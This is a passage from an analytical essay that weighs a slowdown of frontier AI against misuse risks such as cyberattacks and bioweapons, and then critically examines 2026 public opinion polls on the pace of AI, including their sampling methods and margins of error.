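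Now suppose nobody knows which software is vulnerable until the new model finds the flaws, and fixing them then takes six months. The utilities are exposed for six months whether the model arrives after 12 months or 24, so a slowdown postpones the danger without reducing it. Giving the model to the utilities and their suppliers six months before anyone else would help.

A slowdown would help with some defences, such as replacing old equipment at utilities and training hospital staff, because this work can be done before anyone knows what the next model will do. It would help much less with defences that people can identify only once the next model exists.

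### Objections to the argument

Criminals can misuse existing AI models without waiting for new ones. As Axios points out, some of these are open models, which anyone can download and adapt in private, beyond the reach of any regulator. Slowing AI development would not take them out of circulation. The Institute's cybersecurity respondents add that most organisations have such weak basic security that attackers using AI don't need new methods. One expected AI systems to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations".

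As this objection shows, a slowdown wouldn't end misuse, but its supporters can reply that they want to prevent the worst cases. Fraudsters can use today's models to empty bank accounts, which is a reason to improve banking security, but it has little bearing on whether developers should hurry to build a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Axios also thinks frontier models are much more likely than open ones to produce something really new. But if open models kept improving while the frontier slowed, they would reach the same abilities, so the slowdown would have to cover their developers too.

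Pachocki's objection to a slowdown applies here too, since slowing AI would delay defenders' tools as well as attackers'. Of the 42 people who answered the Institute for Security and Technology's questions on cybersecurity, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains in defence, yet 57% expected it to shift the balance towards attackers. These expectations are compatible if attackers gain more, or gain sooner. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, 52% thought AI favoured attackers and 12% thought it favoured defenders. The groups are so small that, even for random samples, the margins of error would be about 15 points for the 57% and 20 for the 52%.

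The case for delay is probably stronger in biology than in computing. Once written, a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day if their owners keep them up to date. A vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, and AI can shorten only some of those steps. A slowdown of all frontier AI would apply to both fields alike, and might harm computer security more than it helped.

Less careful developers may not slow down, which is a problem for any slowdown. When the worry is misuse, it matters because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose one company has the strongest model and good safeguards, while a careless rival is six months behind. If only the careful company slows down, the rival may catch up, and attackers would then have a model that is just as capable but has weaker safeguards. Countries have the same problem. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial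 Intelligence* gives the example of a country that regulates AI with dangerous capabilities but remains at risk because others don't.

Supporters of a slowdown mostly accept this, which is why Amodei and others ask for a joint one. A company can also withhold a model while it continues to develop the next one. It then loses less of its lead and still keeps the model away from attackers, but it must keep the model secret, because the benefit is lost if someone steals a copy.

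### What else a person worried about misuse might want

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) fears the people who will use AI to hurt others, but he does not ask for slower development. He favours domestic and international political solutions and cooperation within the industry. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. This is a large assumption, since a system can be very capable and still pursue a harmful goal, but his worry about people doesn't depend on it.

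Practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology had the most confidence in model testing and technical safeguards to prevent an AI catastrophe. About three-quarters rated testing 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness. They had the least confidence in international coordination, which a worldwide slowdown would need. Even so, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Such agreements would restrict military uses of AI but not the pace of research.

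Other measures target the steps where an attacker needs something besides AI. To build a virus from a computer design, an attacker typically has to order DNA from a company that makes it, and the company can check the order against known dangers. Of the 25 people who answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons, 20% chose AI screening of such orders as the most useful application of AI against these threats. Another 20% chose faster development of medical countermeasures, and 36% chose watching for new pathogens. All of these would work against someone using a model that is already public, but a slowdown can't. In computer security, the equivalent is to pay for better protection at small water and power companies, which several respondents considered the most exposed.

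Some people would change the kind of AI being developed instead of the speed of development. When the Institute asked which kind of AI system to prioritise, only 10% of the practitioners chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. A narrow system for finding software flaws would help defenders but couldn't plan a fraud or design a virus, though attackers could still use it to find flaws.

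The Delphi estimates suggest that measures like these would help but leave a large risk. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, and their estimate for misalignment fell by a similar proportion, from about 17% to 9%. These estimates give little support to the common idea that ordinary safeguards can deal with misuse while only a slowdown can deal with loss of control. However, the experts may have had very different measures in mind, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and some may even have counted a modest slowdown as pragmatic.

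## What the public said in the polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, soon after the leaders of the main AI companies called for slower development, several pollsters asked ordinary people about the pace of AI. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a separate poll found that they wanted to slow it but not stop it. In six Western countries, about half of respondents wanted a pause.

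### "Too fast" in the United States

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives the results, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. They are close to those in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from a survey in February:

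| Pace of AI | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers, which add up to 99%. If Pew's unsure respondents had also had to choose, some would probably have said "too fast", raising the February figure above 63%. The two polls therefore give no sign that this opinion spread between February and September, even though Amodei argues that AI sped up drastically over the summer. The majority already existed seven months before the company leaders spoke, so they didn't create it.

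Other measures did change. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of public warnings about the technology.

Not everyone who thinks AI is moving fast wants to slow it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who said that AI "progresses fast on its own" but that "the speed doesn't really bother me". The poll question was also about AI technology in general, so respondents could have been thinking of chatbots in schools or data centres near their town, which a slowdown in frontier AI development might not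 affect for years.

The figure also varies between polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of the voters in one poll said AI was moving too fast. That is about 14 points lower than AP-NORC's figure, and the gap is too large to be due to chance if both samples were of ordinary size. One poll surveyed voters and the other surveyed adults in general, and the two may have offered different answer choices.

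### How a probability sample differs from an open invitation

AP-NORC drew its respondents from AmeriSpeak, a panel that NORC builds by selecting US homes at random and inviting their residents to join. Nearly every home has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. If a publisher posts an open invitation to AI specialists, the respondents select themselves, and they usually know the topic before they decide whether to take part.

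A probability panel loses people as well. Some households refuse to join, some members drop out, and others ignore a particular poll. Often fewer than one in ten of the people originally selected answer, compared with 15% for the AI Impacts survey. These losses usually distort the results less, because people join the panel to answer questions on many subjects, before they know that one will be AI. They could still skew the results if, for example, people who distrust technology are less willing to join panels.

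Pollsters can correct part of the distortion by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others. Suppose people under 30 are 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, and 80% of them say "too fast", compared with 60% of everyone else. The raw result is 62%. Counting the young respondents at their true share of the population raises it to 64%. Weighting requires reliable population figures, which the census provides for US adults. There is no census of AI specialists, so Cybernews could not have corrected its sample of 103 in the same way.

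Weighting increased the poll's margin of error. The formula for a simple random sample gives 2.1 points for 2,140 people, but AP-NORC published 2.9, because a sample carries less information when some answers count more than others. A simple random sample of about 1,140 people would have the same margin. Readers can still be confident that a majority of Americans would say "too fast".

The AP-NORC poll's better sample makes it good evidence of what Americans think about the pace of AI. But it is very little evidence of whether they are right, because many people in a public poll have never thought about how companies train frontier models and may answer from a general feeling about technology.

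### Slowing but not stopping

Of the public polls, the CBS News poll published on 18 September came closest to the question put to the Cybernews specialists, because it distinguished slowing AI development from stopping it. Americans preferred slowing, which is evidence that people who say AI development is "too fast" don't necessarily want to end it.

The headline result is consistent with very different levels of support, though. It would be accurate if 60% of Americans chose slowing and 10% chose stopping, but also if 35% chose slowing, 30% the current pace, 20% faster development and 15% a stop. Nearly four in ten of the Cybernews specialists wanted a slowdown, so the public would be far more favourable to one than the specialists in the first case and slightly less favourable in the second. The CBS result therefore shows the direction of American opinion, but it can't establish a gap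 between the public and the specialists.

Support for regulating AI is a poor measure of support for slowing its development. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said the government should regulate AI strictly because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Someone who wants strict rules on how banks and hospitals use AI may not object to how fast companies develop it.

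### A pause in six countries

The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France for the news organisation Politico, and asked them about a pause. The survey ran from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his essay, so many respondents had probably just seen his warning in the news. The results here come from a second-hand account on a Ukrainian regional news site, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Молотов, 2026). The wording below is translated from it and may differ from what respondents read.

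Depending on the country, between 45.1% and 50.8% agreed that AI is already advanced enough and that further development needs a pause. Between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted work on more powerful models to continue, because they expected large benefits for humanity. The rest, somewhere between 9% and 24% in each country, chose neither.

The published margin of error is 2.2 points, which is what the simple formula gives for 2,000 people. It apparently doesn't account for weighting, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even with the published margin, the poll can't show that a majority wanted a pause in any of the six countries, since the highest figure is only 0.8 points above half. It does show more support for pausing than for continuing, because the smallest possible lead is 5.3 points and chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

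These answers combined a policy with a reason for it. A person might want a pause so that researchers have time to make models safe, but also think AI is nowhere near advanced enough to cure the diseases they care about. That person would have had trouble agreeing with the whole statement in favor of a pause. Someone who expected few benefits from AI but thought a pause would let China take the lead would have had trouble agreeing with the alternative.

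Neither answer described a slowdown. If Public First had offered that option, some people from both sides would probably have chosen it, and fewer would have supported a pause. The results are therefore compatible with CBS's finding that Americans don't want to stop AI, especially since a pause is temporary.

The six wealthy Western countries also don't represent the world. Gallup found more people with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Someone who enjoys using a chatbot can still want its successor delayed, but the Gallup result is a reason not to assume that half of people in India or Nigeria would also choose a pause.

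### Jobs, human control and competition

AP-NORC asked about government priorities as well as the pace of AI development. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also considered economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly important. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

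Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast (76% to 54%), though similar shares of each party gave high priority to human control and to protecting workers. These two priorities were the most popular, but they can't explain the 22-point gap. That makes it doubtful that they are why people think AI is moving too fast. Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans cared more about growth and competing with China, so these differences are more likely explanations. Party loyalty may also matter, because President Trump has opposed a slowdown and Democrats had a reason to disagree with him.

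The Republican majority is less certain than the Democratic one. If about 800 Republicans took part, the margin of error on their 54% would be nearly 5 points after weighting, so the true figure could be just under half. Ortutay and Sanders also report that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than those aged 60 or older.

The US government's main argument against slowing down is that China would not, but fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China highly important for AI policy. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't see why another country's actions should oblige the United States to do the same. Those who gave competition a low priority might still change their minds if China took the lead, which the poll didn't ask them to imagine.

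Many of those who want AI slowed may doubt that anyone in government would do it well. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. When asked about the parties, 39% trusted neither to handle it, 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

Jobs are the most concrete of the public's worries. In a separate poll of 2,064 US adults in May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, while 18% expected an increase and 17% no effect. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports the same worry in Pew's survey of 37 countries, along with pessimism about economic inequality. Researchers put much less emphasis on jobs. In UCL's survey, about 7% of their answers about what worried them most mentioned jobs, but that question was open-ended, while the pollsters asked the public about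 jobs directly.

A frontier slowdown might do little for some of the people with this worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the highway day and night. A company could build and deploy those trucks using specialised systems while frontier development slowed. Office workers have more to gain, since general-purpose models are the systems most likely to take over their tasks. But employers could still find new uses for existing models during a slowdown.

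### Whether the polls separate misuse from loss of control

AP-NORC's respondents could have understood "human control" in several ways. Theusch mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on people. Others may have wanted a person, rather than a program, to decide who gets a job or a loan. In the Rutgers survey, people were fairly comfortable with giving AI a role in decisions but didn't want it to have the final say. So an unknown number of the eight in ten who gave human control a high priority were not thinking about losing control to rogue AI.

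The six-country poll asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% in each country called this almost inevitable or saw a substantial or moderate risk, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk was very low or didn't exist. On average, 12% chose the most extreme answer and 25.8% chose "moderate". The answers don't show how respondents thought this would happen. Someone who feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone who feared an AI system escaping its developers could both have answered "substantial". The answers also can't be compared with the median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey, since one person may call a 5% chance of extinction moderate and another very low.

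The September CBS News poll comes closest to measuring worry about loss of control alone. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which excludes cases where a criminal instructs a model. An even larger share had another worry. If that worry was about people using AI to do harm, then misuse worried more of the public than loss of control did, in line with the Cybernews survey, where most specialists named misuse as the main risk. But the public could report both worries without ranking them.
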